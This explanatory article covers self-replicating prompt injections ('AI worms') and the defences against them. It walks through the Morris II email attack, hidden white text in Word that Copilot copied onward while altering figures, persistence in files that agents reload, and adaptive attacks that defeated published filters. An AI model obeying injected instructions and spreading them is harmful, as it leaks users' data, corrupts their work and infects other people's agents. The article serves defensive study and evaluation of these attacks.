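# Defences against self-replicating prompts: filtering, isolation and limited permissions, and where they fail

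## How a prompt gets one AI agent to pass it to the next

A self-replicating prompt is text that makes an AI agent carry out an instruction and pass that instruction on to other agents. Researchers and journalists often call it an AI worm, after the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The prompt spreads in a similar way, but it is ordinary language in an email, document or chat message rather than a program. It spreads because language models act on the text they read. Every defence interrupts this copying at a particular point.

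### Agents, retrieval and injected instructions

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, which are functions for tasks such as sending mail, editing files, running commands or searching the web. The program around the model describes these tools to it. When the model's output calls for a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input. That input, called the context, is one long text containing the developer's rules, the user's request, earlier tool results and the contents of any email or web page the agent has opened.

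Much of the context may come from a store of documents. On its own, a model can draw only on its training data, so developers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to connect it to a company's files or a user's mailbox. An embedding algorithm turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. When a request arrives, the software turns it into a vector too, ranks the documents by their similarity to it, and places the closest ones in the context. Who wrote a document doesn't affect whether it is selected unless the developer adds a rule about authorship.

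This arrangement allows prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions placed in the text it processes, against its user's wishes. The injection is indirect if the text comes from a third party's email, page or file. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail, and one message contains a line telling the agent to forward the others. A human secretary would know that this line was not an order from their employer. The model can't tell as reliably, because the message and the user's request both reach it as text in the same context. OpenAI trains its models to recognise such injections but still describes robustness against them as "a hard, open problem".

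An ordinary prompt injection affects only the agent that reads it, so the attacker has to send another message to reach a second agent. A self-replicating prompt also includes an instruction to copy the prompt somewhere another agent will read it. Agents that follow this instruction spread the prompt without further messages from the attacker.

### The copying loop

The spread runs through five steps:

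1. An agent reads the text, either directly or because retrieval has placed it in the context.
2. The agent obeys the text as though it came from the user.
3. The agent copies the text into something that it is writing, or inserts a link or other pointer to a place where the text stands.
4. The agent sends what it has written, or stores it.
5. Another agent reads the result, and the loop begins again.

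A carrier is whatever holds the injection between one agent and the next, and a hop is one transmission from an infected agent to another. Emails are the best-studied carriers, but others work. *Prompt Infection*, an early study that *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) discusses as a forerunner, passed malicious instructions between models that exchanged messages directly. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* deals with files that agents load again in later sessions. The next reader of such a file may be the same agent on the following day, so the injection survives after the conversation that brought it in has ended. This survival in files or memory is called persistence.

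A failure at any step ends that line of transmission. The agent may never encounter the text, may read it and ignore it, may obey it but garble the copy, or may write a perfect copy but have no way to send it. A defender trying to stop the spread can therefore tolerate some agents reading and even obeying an injection, as long as the copies do not get out. A defender protecting a single agent against theft or sabotage can tolerate less, because the damage may be complete as soon as the agent obeys.

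### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, demonstrated the full loop with an attack they named Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. The study later appeared at ACM CCS 2025, an academic conference on computer security. The attack targeted the kind of email assistant that Microsoft and Google build into their office software. Such an assistant stores the user's mail, retrieves related messages when the user wants to write something, and has a model draft the text. To avoid releasing a worm, the researchers attacked an assistant they had built themselves and filled it with mail from the Enron dataset, a public archive of the failed energy company's correspondence.

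The attacker in this scenario can only send the victim an email, and knows nothing about the model, the retrieval software or the contents of the victim's mailbox. The victim's assistant files the message with the rest of the incoming mail, which poisons the store before any model has acted on the message. When the victim later asks for a draft on a related subject, the software retrieves the attacker's message among others, and the model follows the instructions in it. The draft then contains an ordinary reply, a copy of the injected text, and private details from the other retrieved messages. When the victim sends the draft, the recipient's assistant files it, and a second store is poisoned.

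Cohen and colleagues define the prompt by what a model does with it. It has three parts: *j*, a jailbreak, meaning text that gets the model to set aside its usual rules; *r*, an instruction to repeat the input in the output; and *m*, the attacker's task. If *G* is the model and ‖ joins pieces of text, the prompt is self-replicating when

G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

where *pre* and *suf* are any harmless text before and after the prompt, and *p₂* is the product of the attacker's task, such as a list of telephone numbers. The harmless text changes at every hop while *j*, *r* and *m* come out as they went in, so the output of one model is a working input for the next. The same property gives a defender something to look for, and the researchers built a guardrail (a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs) on the resemblance between what goes in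 and what comes out.

The prompt in Morris II affected only the text of the email, while the user and the mail program decided where it went. The stolen details therefore went to whomever the user was writing to, not back to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues describe the harm as embarrassment, or as spam, phishing and propaganda if the attacker chooses a different task. The infection could spread only as fast as people emailed each other, and a person who read the draft before sending it could see the stolen details. Neither limit applies to an agent that chooses recipients and sends mail by itself.

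#### The measured spread

For the main test, the researchers built a store of 100 emails for each of 20 Enron employees and added the poisoned message as the 101st. Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote 1,000 new emails from subject lines, expanded 1,000 drafts and answered 1,000 received emails. The score for each task was the product of three rates: how often retrieval picked up the poisoned message, how often the model reproduced the prompt, and how often at least one private item came with it. With 20 emails in the context, replies and expanded drafts scored around 20 percent, meaning that about one outgoing email in five carried both the prompt and private data. New emails scored lower because their subject lines had little in common with the poisoned message, so retrieval seldom picked it up.

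That figure could be too low or too high. The researchers counted only identical copies, and a slightly altered copy may well work, so the model probably produced working copies more often than the score indicates. But twenty emails were a fifth of each mailbox. In a real mailbox with many thousands of messages, twenty would be a tiny share, and the poisoned message would have to compete with far more messages for one of those places.

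Retrieval seems to have been the step that most limited the spread. How often the assistant retrieved a poisoned message depended heavily on factors other than how readily the model follows instructions. When the assistant retrieved 70 percent of the mailbox, it included the poisoned message 77.1 percent of the time with one harmless opening paragraph and 19.5 percent with another. The embedding algorithm also mattered. When the assistant retrieved 60 percent of the mailbox, it included the message in 57.1 percent of cases with Google's algorithm and 19.9 percent with the smallest of the alternatives.

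A larger context helps the prompt spread, because the poisoned message is more likely to be in it, but it made the theft less accurate. In a separate test of collecting email addresses, the model's F1 score (a combined measure of completeness and correctness, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.78 with 10 emails in the context to 0.58 with 100. Over the same range, the share of addresses that the model had made up rose from 26 to 37 percent.

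To see how long the prompt would last, the researchers arranged the 20 employees in 50 random orders and passed the prompt down each line, with each assistant's output becoming the next one's input. They placed the poisoned message in the context every time, so the result did not depend on whether retrieval found it. The model reproduced the prompt and carried out the task in more than 90 percent of cases up to the eleventh hop. Between the twelfth and twentieth hops, the rate fell to between 40 and 80 percent, depending on the size of the context. The researchers attributed the decline to the randomness in a model's output. A copying error in one email carries over to every later copy made from it.

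They repeated the chain with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with ten emails in the context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at about 100 percent throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was down to 64 percent at the twentieth hop. The makers of these 2024 models have since replaced them several times and trained the successors against prompt injection, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to current systems. The mechanism remains more relevant, because assistants still place strangers' text in the same context as the user's request.

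### When the spread grows and when it dies out

Epidemiologists summarise an infection by its reproduction number, R. For prompts, R is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects in a population where the others are still susceptible. Below 1 the spread dies out; above 1 it grows. A simple estimate is

R = c × p × D

Here *c* is the number of agents that an infected agent reaches in one cycle, *p* is the probability that a contact leads to infection, and *D* is the number of cycles the agent stays infectious. A cycle can be any fixed period, such as a day or a working session.

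Suppose an agent writes to five others per cycle, and each has a 10 percent chance of being infected. If the agent is infectious for one cycle, R is 5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. A hundred infected agents then infect 50, those infect 25, and the outbreak stops after about 200 agents in all. If the injection sits in a file that the agent reloads for ten cycles, R is 5 × 0.1 × 10 = 5, and one infected agent leads to 5, then 25, then 125. The agents are equally susceptible in both cases, and R is higher in the second only because the infection lasts longer.

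Most defences act mainly on one of the three terms. Filters and training lower *p*. Limited permissions lower *c*, since an agent allowed to write to only one address cannot reach five. Isolation and clean-up shorten *D*. The table applies some simple, invented defences to the second case.

| Defence | c | p | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| A filter that stops nine injections in ten | 5 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 |
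| One permitted recipient per cycle | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Clean-up after every cycle | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each term cut by half | 2.5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.625 |

The last row is perhaps the most useful. Because the terms multiply, three mediocre measures can together bring R below 1 when none of them would do so alone. This makes stopping an outbreak easier than protecting every agent, but it also achieves less. With R at 0.5, the attacker still reaches everyone they write to directly, and some of those recipients' contacts.

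Morris II gives a rough idea of real values. If one email in five carries the infection, an assistant infects one other on average after emailing five different people, provided that all five use a similar assistant. The poisoned message stays in the store until somebody deletes it, so *D* is long and the assistant soon writes five emails. Spread in the laboratory depended heavily on the recipients all having the assistant, which they did by design. Outside the laboratory, *c* counts only contacts who have an agent reading their mail, and it grows as more people connect one. In August 2026 the security writer Miessler, in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, described attackers who collect addresses for months or years and wait to attack until enough of the owners have connected an agent.

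The formula gives only an average. One agent that posts to a channel with hundreds of readers can spread the prompt to more agents than a hundred agents that each write to one colleague. Contacts also overlap, so growth slows as more messages go to agents that are already infected. And *p* can change from hop to hop, as the garbled copies in the Morris II chains show. But a decline that late would do little to contain the spread. With R at 2, a single infected agent leads to more than 2,000 new infections at the eleventh hop alone, before the copies begin to fail.

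### The attacker who knows the defence

Any value of *p* holds only for a particular set of attacks. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and revises the attack until it works or the attacker gives up. This is easy to automate, and OpenAI has done so for its own testing with GPT-Red, a model that sends a prompt, observes the target model's response, and tries again.

A low failure rate protects less than it seems to against such an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63 percent after 100 attempts and 95 percent after 300. Real attackers should do better, since they learn from their failures. Self-replication makes this worse because the attacker has to find a working text only once, and the infected agents then deliver it to every other agent that runs the same model behind the same filter. A defence may have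 a *p* near zero for a fixed list of test injections but a high *p* for the text that actually spreads. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their own guardrail on unfamiliar prompts and mail but never against an adaptive attacker.

The other two terms depend less on wording. No prompt can give an agent a mail tool that its developer left out. But *D* is open to attack wherever an agent can write to files it will later load. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an injection that installs itself in two places in such a file.

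### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

The name "AI worm" also covers malware that uses a language model to break into computers, such as the University of Toronto prototype presented in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026). That malware spreads by taking over machines, whereas a self-replicating prompt spreads through other people's working agents, which use the access they already have.

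That kind of malware aside, no public report up to mid-November 2026 appears to confirm that a self-replicating prompt has spread from agent to agent in the wild. The nearest case is a demonstration in a commercial product. Joos (2026) reports in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document where human readers would not see them. When someone used the document as a source in Microsoft's Copilot for Word, Copilot followed the instructions and copied them into the new file, which could then infect the next. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March 2026, and two attempts to fix it failed. Måløy published after 144 days without a fix, but withheld the text of the injection. The demonstration shows that a prompt could replicate itself through software that people use at work, though nobody has reported an outbreak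 from it.

OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that it had found such prompts against its own GPT models, but it saw no sign of them in real incidents or anywhere outside its training environments, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). That statement covers only OpenAI's own discoveries, so it doesn't rule out prompts found by others. The most prominent attack in the November news isn't evidence of their use either. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes a system that found and exploited software flaws without human help, which puts it in the same category as the Toronto prototype.

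Plain prompt injection, however, is well established outside the laboratory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on 542,207 open-source components that the security company Ox Security examined between July and October 2026. Among the components that the company flagged as suspicious, 22 percent of MCP servers (programs that supply agents with tools) and 26 percent of agent skills (packages of instructions that users add to an agent) contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and 44 percent of the skills contained instructions to send data out. The article mentions no instruction to copy the text onward. An attacker could easily add one, and the absence of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a copied paragraph at the foot of an email looks much like any other quoted text, and few organisations record what their agents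 read and write in enough detail to trace it from one agent to the next.

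## Screening what an agent reads

The earliest chance to break the copying loop is before the model reads a text. A program can inspect each incoming email, web page or file, then block it, clean it or mark it as untrusted. If this keeps the agent from obeying an injection, the agent will not copy it either, so successful screening protects both the agent and everyone it writes to. Screening lowers *p*, the term in the reproduction number R for the probability that a contact leads to infection.

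Where a mail system screens messages also affects whether the carrier persists. A system that screens messages before filing them can keep the carrier out of the store. If it screens only the messages that retrieval selects, the carrier stays in the store, and the screen has to catch it every time it is retrieved.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 papers on defences against prompt injection. Eleven are about filtering text with either a small classifier or a large language model, and another seven are about changing how the prompt presents the text.

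### Classifiers that score the text

A classifier takes text and returns a score for how closely it resembles an injection. If the score passes a threshold, the program around the agent withholds the text or answers with a stock refusal. Developers usually start with a model from the BERT family, a group of small language models that process text but don't generate it, and train it further on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks. Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and a research system called PIGuard were all built this way.

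A small model adds little delay, which is the main reason to use one instead of a large model. The harmless text it blocks is a bigger problem than the delay. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested Protect AI's detector on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent office and banking tasks and plants injections in the data its tools return. The detector flagged 28 percent of the harmless tool results and missed 22 percent of those containing an injection. At that rate, an agent that receives 200 harmless results a day would lose about 56 of them.

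A developer can raise the classifier's threshold for flagging text to reduce false alarms, but more injections then get through. No threshold fully separates injections from legitimate text, because the two overlap. A request to send a file to a colleague can be routine in one email and an attack in another, depending on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and a classifier can't determine either from the text.

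### A second model that removes the injection

Blocking a long report because of one bad line deprives the user of the rest. PromptArmor cuts out the line instead. Its guardrail is an ordinary large language model, which Shi and colleagues instruct for the job without any further training. It works as follows:

1. A tool returns a text, and the program sends it to the guardrail model before the agent's own model reads it.
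2. The guardrail model decides whether the text contains an injection. A clean text goes on to the agent unchanged.
3. If there is an injection, the guardrail model writes out the passage.
4. Ordinary code finds the passage in the original and deletes it. Models often change spacing or punctuation when they copy, so the code looks for the same words in the same order, whatever characters stand between them.
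5. The agent receives the remaining text and continues with the user's task.

The guardrail model can also compare what the agent reads with the user's request, so it may detect an instruction that sounds innocent but has nothing to do with the task.

AgentDojo contains 97 user tasks set in a simulated bank, travel service, office workspace and Slack account. Each of its 629 tests pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, and the benchmark checks the final state of the simulated accounts to determine whether each was achieved. Shi and colleagues built their agents on GPT-4.1 and attacked them with four well-known attack templates. They counted an attacker's goal as reached if any of the four worked.

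| Defence | Harmless results flagged | Injections missed | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 72.0% | 0.00% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 76.4% | 0.08% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
| Protect AI's detector | 28.4% | 22.0% | 29.7% | 18.9% |
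| Delimiters around untrusted text | – | – | 67.5% | 51.5% |

With a good guardrail model, the agents completed more of their users' tasks than they did with no defence, because they no longer carried out the attacker's tasks instead. GPT-4.1's result as a guardrail is surprising at first, because the undefended agents that obeyed more than half of the attacks ran on the same model. A model that often follows an attacker's instructions while answering mail can apparently still recognise them when its only task is to look for them.

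However, the guardrail model has to be fairly capable. GPT-3.5 did not recognise the term "prompt injection" and missed 60 percent of injections until the researchers added a definition to its instructions. They also tested three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63 percent of harmless results. With reasoning turned on, it instead missed 76 percent of injections. The version with 32 billion parameters made almost no errors of either kind. The good results don't seem to come from memorising the benchmark, AgentDojo. When given the beginnings of its texts, GPT-4.1 closely matched the rest in only 3.5 percent of cases.

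Shi and colleagues don't report how much delay PromptArmor adds, but it makes at least one extra call to a large model before the agent can read each tool result. Wang and colleagues timed two other defences that use extra model calls to check an agent's actions, and agents with these defences took 1.9 and 3.1 times as long as an undefended agent. PromptArmor's delay could differ considerably, since it depends on the guardrail model and the length of the texts.

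PromptArmor may also remove instructions that users want an agent to follow, for instance when they ask it to install software by following a README file. Wang and colleagues place PromptArmor among the 34 defences in their review that cannot support such tasks. AgentDojo doesn't cover them. Its tasks come entirely from the user's request, so a guardrail can delete every instruction it finds in a document and still get a false-positive rate close to zero.

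### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes how content looks to the model without removing any of it. The program can put delimiters around an email, repeat a special mark throughout it, or re-encode it so that it no longer resembles ordinary instructions. The developer explains the marking in their own instructions to the model and tells it to treat anything marked as data. Spotlighting doesn't use a separate detector to withhold text.

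The method therefore has no false positives in the usual sense. In tests on GPT-4o mini, Wang and colleagues found that agents using delimiters took 94 percent of the undefended agent's time and 97 percent of its input tokens (the units of text a model processes), so the delimiters added no measurable overhead. Re-encoding is more demanding because the model has to decode the text before it can use it, and a weaker model may do this badly.

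Delimiters also achieved very little, reducing attack success from 54.5 to 51.5 percent in Shi and colleagues' tests. They are just more text in the same context, and nothing forces the model to respect them. An attacker who knows the delimiters can also imitate them, so some developers vary them at random. This guards against imitation, but the model may still obey an instruction that is clearly inside the delimiters.

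### Why a perfect score on a fixed set proves little

*A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) describes two defences built from cooperating language models. In one, a coordinator reads each request and refuses suspicious ones before they reach the main model. In the other, a guard checks the main model's answer before the user sees it. The paper reports a result as good as PromptArmor's: no attack succeeded in tests on ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B, two older chat models, using 55 fixed attacks in eight categories.

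The paper reports 400 runs, but half of them had no defence. Of the 200 defended runs, 100 used a simple filter that looked for patterns the researchers had taken from the attack set itself. No attacks succeeded against that filter either. Hossain and colleagues conclude that thorough detection matters more than a sophisticated design. A simpler explanation is that the test was too easy to reveal differences between the designs. In its multi-agent part, attacks succeeded in only 25 of the 100 undefended runs. The attacks also arrived as users' requests to a question-and-answer program, whereas a self-replicating prompt reaches an agent in text from someone other than the user.

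Testing a defence on a larger fixed set of attacks would not show how well it handles an adaptive attacker. If a defence stops all 200 attacks drawn independently from some population, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate for that population is below about 1.5 percent. But an adaptive attacker doesn't sample from that population, and the attacks that matter are the ones missing from the test set. A pattern filter that catches every attack on its own list may fail on the first reworded one. A scanner for agent add-ons had the same weakness and let reworded text through.

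Shi and colleagues went further than Hossain and colleagues by testing PromptArmor with AgentVigil, a program that generates attack templates, keeps the ones that work and varies them. The five best templates it developed against agents protected by PromptArmor succeeded in only 0.34 percent of cases. This is encouraging, but those templates were also fairly weak against agents with no defence, succeeding in 37 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent for templates AgentVigil had developed against undefended agents. PromptArmor may force attackers to use weaker texts, or the search may not have found a good attack. An experiment with one search program cannot distinguish between these explanations.

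### Attacks that adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against much stronger attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, and the others target prompt injection.

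All the attacks used the same basic loop, in which the attacker proposes some texts, scores them by what the defended system does, selects the most promising and revises them. OpenAI's GPT-Red automates a similar process. Nasr and colleagues carried it out in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording would help. They need access to the model's internals, and the researchers found them unreliable for text.
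- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it when its proposals work. The attacking model had five tries in each session and could look at the system's response after every one.
- Search keeps a pool of candidate texts. One language model rewrites them, and a second grades the results from 1 to 10, so that a near miss can guide the next attempt. The search could query the target up to 800 times for each test.
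- Human red-teaming means paying people to break the system. More than 500 people entered an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

Every defence largely failed. Attacks using reinforcement learning beat RPO, a defence that adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, in 98 percent of cases. Against the three defences that train the model itself, attacks succeeded in 96 percent of cases for MetaSecAlign and in every case tested for Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Two more defences rely on a secret. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while the suspect text is in its context, and treats the text as an injection if the model fails. Some texts passed this check and still redirected the main model to a different task, which it did with over 80 percent accuracy. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an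 alarm if the agent takes the same actions.

The table shows the AgentDojo results for the defences that screen or mark text, and for MELON and "sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attack is one of AgentDojo's own templates, and the adaptive attack is the automated search.

| Defence | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
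|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI's detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, but the search succeeded in 75 percent of tests. Anyone who tested a filter on GPT-5 Mini with the fixed attack would therefore have reported a perfect defence, even if the filter did nothing.

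Among the classifiers, PromptGuard interfered least with the agent's work but stopped very few attacks. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it cut the share of completed tasks almost in half. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would remain as resistant if its developers tuned it to an acceptable false-positive rate. Many of the attacks that got through looked like ordinary office notices, so a detector that caught them would also flag much real office mail.

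GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a defence, the search typically needed 58 queries to break GPT-5 Mini and 13 to break Gemini. When the defence was spotlighting or PIGuard, the search failed in about half of the tests on GPT-5 Mini. The researchers believe a larger budget would close the gap between the models, but they didn't show it. Both models are now more than a year old. The results for GPT-5 Mini suggest the choice of model can matter more than the choice of filter.

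#### Human attackers

The competitors could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, but nobody told them which defence they faced, or whether there was one. Together they still beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Of the 29 tests that both people and the automated search attempted, the competitors as a group succeeded in all and the search in 69 percent. The best single competitor managed 75 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because up to 500 people worked on each test and the search had only one run.

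Most individual attempts failed, however. In each challenge that Nasr and colleagues break down by model, at most 1.3 percent of submissions beat GPT-5 Mini with a defence in place. Some other models were beaten more often with the defence than without it. For example, 44 percent of submissions beat Gemini 2.5 Flash with spotlighting, compared with 29 percent with no defence. Competitors could submit as often as they liked and improve on texts that already worked, so the rates partly reflect who took part and how long they kept trying. The higher rate therefore doesn't prove that spotlighting made the model weaker.

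#### What these rates mean for a self-replicating prompt

The search tailored each text to one user task and one attacker's goal, and its success rate is the share of tests in which it eventually found a text that worked. That rate is not a value of *p*, because a self-replicating prompt has to work repeatedly, in the mailboxes of strangers who ask their agents for different things. Nasr and colleagues did not measure how often a text that gets past a filter in one setting also gets past it in others. Their results show that a determined attacker can get something past each of these filters, but not how far a single text would spread.

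A self-replicating prompt is also easier to screen for because it must contain an instruction to copy itself. Ordinary mail rarely includes a request to reproduce the whole message, so a guardrail could look for one. None of the twelve defences does this, and the attacks did not have to include such a request.

Adding a second filter helps less than the formula for R would suggest. Two filters that each miss a tenth of injections would together miss one in a hundred if their failures were independent. But most of these classifiers learned from similar examples and tend to miss the same injections, and an attacker can revise a text until it passes both. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined.

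The automated search had an unusual advantage because the researchers gave it each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker would seldom see. But an attacker can often install or subscribe to the same product as the victims and experiment on it in private, and the human competitors won without the scores. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence, because they are easy to add and stop careless attackers. The team did not test defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, because its attacks could not have succeeded against such defences in most of the test scenarios.

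PromptArmor, Shi and colleagues' defence, was not among the twelve either. Nasr and colleagues cite it as a defence whose developers tested it with a generic attack method they had not adapted to it. The criticism is a little harsh, because the attack method, AgentVigil, did receive feedback from the protected agents. Even so, PromptArmor has not been tested against the search or the competitors that defeated the others, so its 0.34 percent is not comparable with the figures in the table.

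Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already made this case for agents in March 2025, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Testing methods have been slow to change. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers in their review used automated optimisation, while all five benchmarks they examined still relied on templates. Their own tests in 2026 used attacks that fit the agent's task, such as a false figure that leads it to the wrong decision. Delimiters and similar changes to the prompt did not make the agents less useful, but they gave hardly any protection.

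### Hidden text in Word documents

Håkon Måløy demonstrated the same contest in a commercial product, Microsoft's Copilot for Word, by putting his instructions in white eight-point type on a white background. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, Word strips out colour and font size before it passes a document to the model. Copilot therefore receives the instructions as plain text, indistinguishable in format from the rest of the document, even though a person sees only blank space.

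Copilot copied the hidden paragraph into the report it was drafting and halved the report's financial figures. The new report could still spread the paragraph after Måløy had removed the original, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. The user didn't have to attach the poisoned document, because Copilot could find it while searching the user's OneDrive for relevant material.

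Hidden text is easy to screen for. Before Word discards the formatting, a program could compare the text on the page with the text that the model is about to receive, and remove anything a reader couldn't see, without having to judge what it means. This would also delete some legitimate material, such as image descriptions for blind readers, unless the developer made exceptions. It would miss injections in visible text, including text that people are unlikely to read, such as page 40 of a long report.

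Microsoft's two fixes used other methods. Måløy reported the problem on 6 March 2026. In early April Microsoft released a new version of Copilot's editing feature, which stopped his original text but not a reworded one. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5. iTnews reports that by the next day Måløy had got past this fix too, in a test with the even newer GPT-5.6. He published on 28 July, 144 days after his report, although researchers usually give a company 90 days.

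In a passage quoted in jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026), Måløy says each fix made the attack harder, since he had to alter his text every time. But the fixes blocked particular texts and did not remove the general weakness he had reported, which is that instructions in a source document can steer Copilot and get it to copy them. Given Nasr and colleagues' results, this is to be expected of a defence that its developers check against known examples.

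Måløy thinks that the problem goes deeper than Microsoft's choice of fixes. He argues that a model has to read a text to judge whether it is safe, and by then the text has begun to influence the judgement. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* quotes him as saying that "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." A separate detector would have the same problem, he argues, because it would have to be about as capable as the model it protects. PromptArmor's results with small models support his claim about how capable a detector must be. But its results with GPT-4.1 suggest that he overstates the influence of a text on the model inspecting it, since GPT-4.1 caught nearly all of the injections that it would often have obeyed as an agent. However, those injections were fixed templates that nobody had written to deceive the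 guardrail, whereas Måløy kept revising his texts until they worked.

He also found that hidden instructions in external emails could make Copilot in Outlook change the times in a summary of the day's meetings, or put internal material into a reply to the attacker. Microsoft took a different approach to fixing this. The fix depends on a label that identifies mail from outside the organisation, and customers have to switch the label on themselves. The label records where a message came from, so an attacker can't change it by rewording the message.

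Måløy advises Word customers to treat every document from outside as untrusted, check source documents before giving them to Copilot, and review whatever Copilot produces. Reading a source document on screen is not enough, because the hidden paragraph is invisible there.

Microsoft told The Register that it had addressed Måløy's findings, but TechRadar notes that the company gave no date for a complete fix. Microsoft may have addressed every text he submitted without fixing the general weakness. On the day he published, he could still reproduce the whole chain with all of Microsoft's changes active, and accounts published up to mid-August 2026 report no later fix.

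## Screening what an agent writes and sends

A guardrail can also check an agent's output before the agent sends or stores it. This check can't undo what an injected prompt has already made the agent do, such as deleting files, but it can keep the prompt from spreading to other agents. In Morris II, the stolen details were in the same draft as the copied prompt, so blocking the draft would also have stopped the theft.

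An output check can also look for evidence of copying, which doesn't exist yet when the input arrives. An injection in an incoming email may read like an ordinary request, but a self-replicating prompt has to reappear in what the agent writes. A program can therefore search the output for a long passage from the texts the agent has just read, without having to interpret it.

### Virtual Donkey

Cohen and colleagues built a guardrail of this kind against Morris II. They named it Virtual Donkey, after a weapon in the video game *Worms*, and later released a public version called DonkeyRail. It runs inside the email program whenever the model finishes a draft:

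1. The program collects the draft and the emails that the model had in its context.
2. It compares the draft with each email using three standard measures of similarity. BLEU counts short sequences of words that occur in both texts. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even with other words in between. METEOR matches single words, including different forms of a word and some synonyms, and lowers the score if the matches are scattered.
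3. For each measure, the program keeps only the highest score.
4. A small classifier turns the three scores into a number between 0 and 1. If that number reaches a threshold, the program warns the user, who decides whether to send the draft.

The classifier with the main results uses logistic regression, which computes

s = σ(b + w₁ × BLEU + w₂ × ROUGE-L + w₃ × METEOR)

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The calculation requires no extra call to a language model, and Cohen and colleagues report that it adds a delay of 7.6 to 38.3 milliseconds.

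To train and test the guardrail, the researchers had a model answer 50 emails for each of 100 Enron employees. The model answered every email twice, once with ten ordinary emails in the context and once with nine ordinary emails and the self-replicating prompt. The researchers used 70 percent of the resulting 10,000 drafts for training and the rest for testing. With the threshold set to catch every infected draft in the test, the guardrail also flagged 1.5 percent of the harmless ones.

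All the infected drafts in that experiment came from one prompt, so the researchers also tried prompts with other tasks, 20 other jailbreaks, and a different collection of mail.

| Test material | Infected drafts caught, default threshold | Harmless drafts flagged, default threshold | Harmless drafts flagged when the threshold catches every infected draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, Enron mail | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
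| New task: adopt a persona | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| New task: advertise a shop | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| New task: add a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| 20 other jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Original prompt, Hillary Clinton's mail | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

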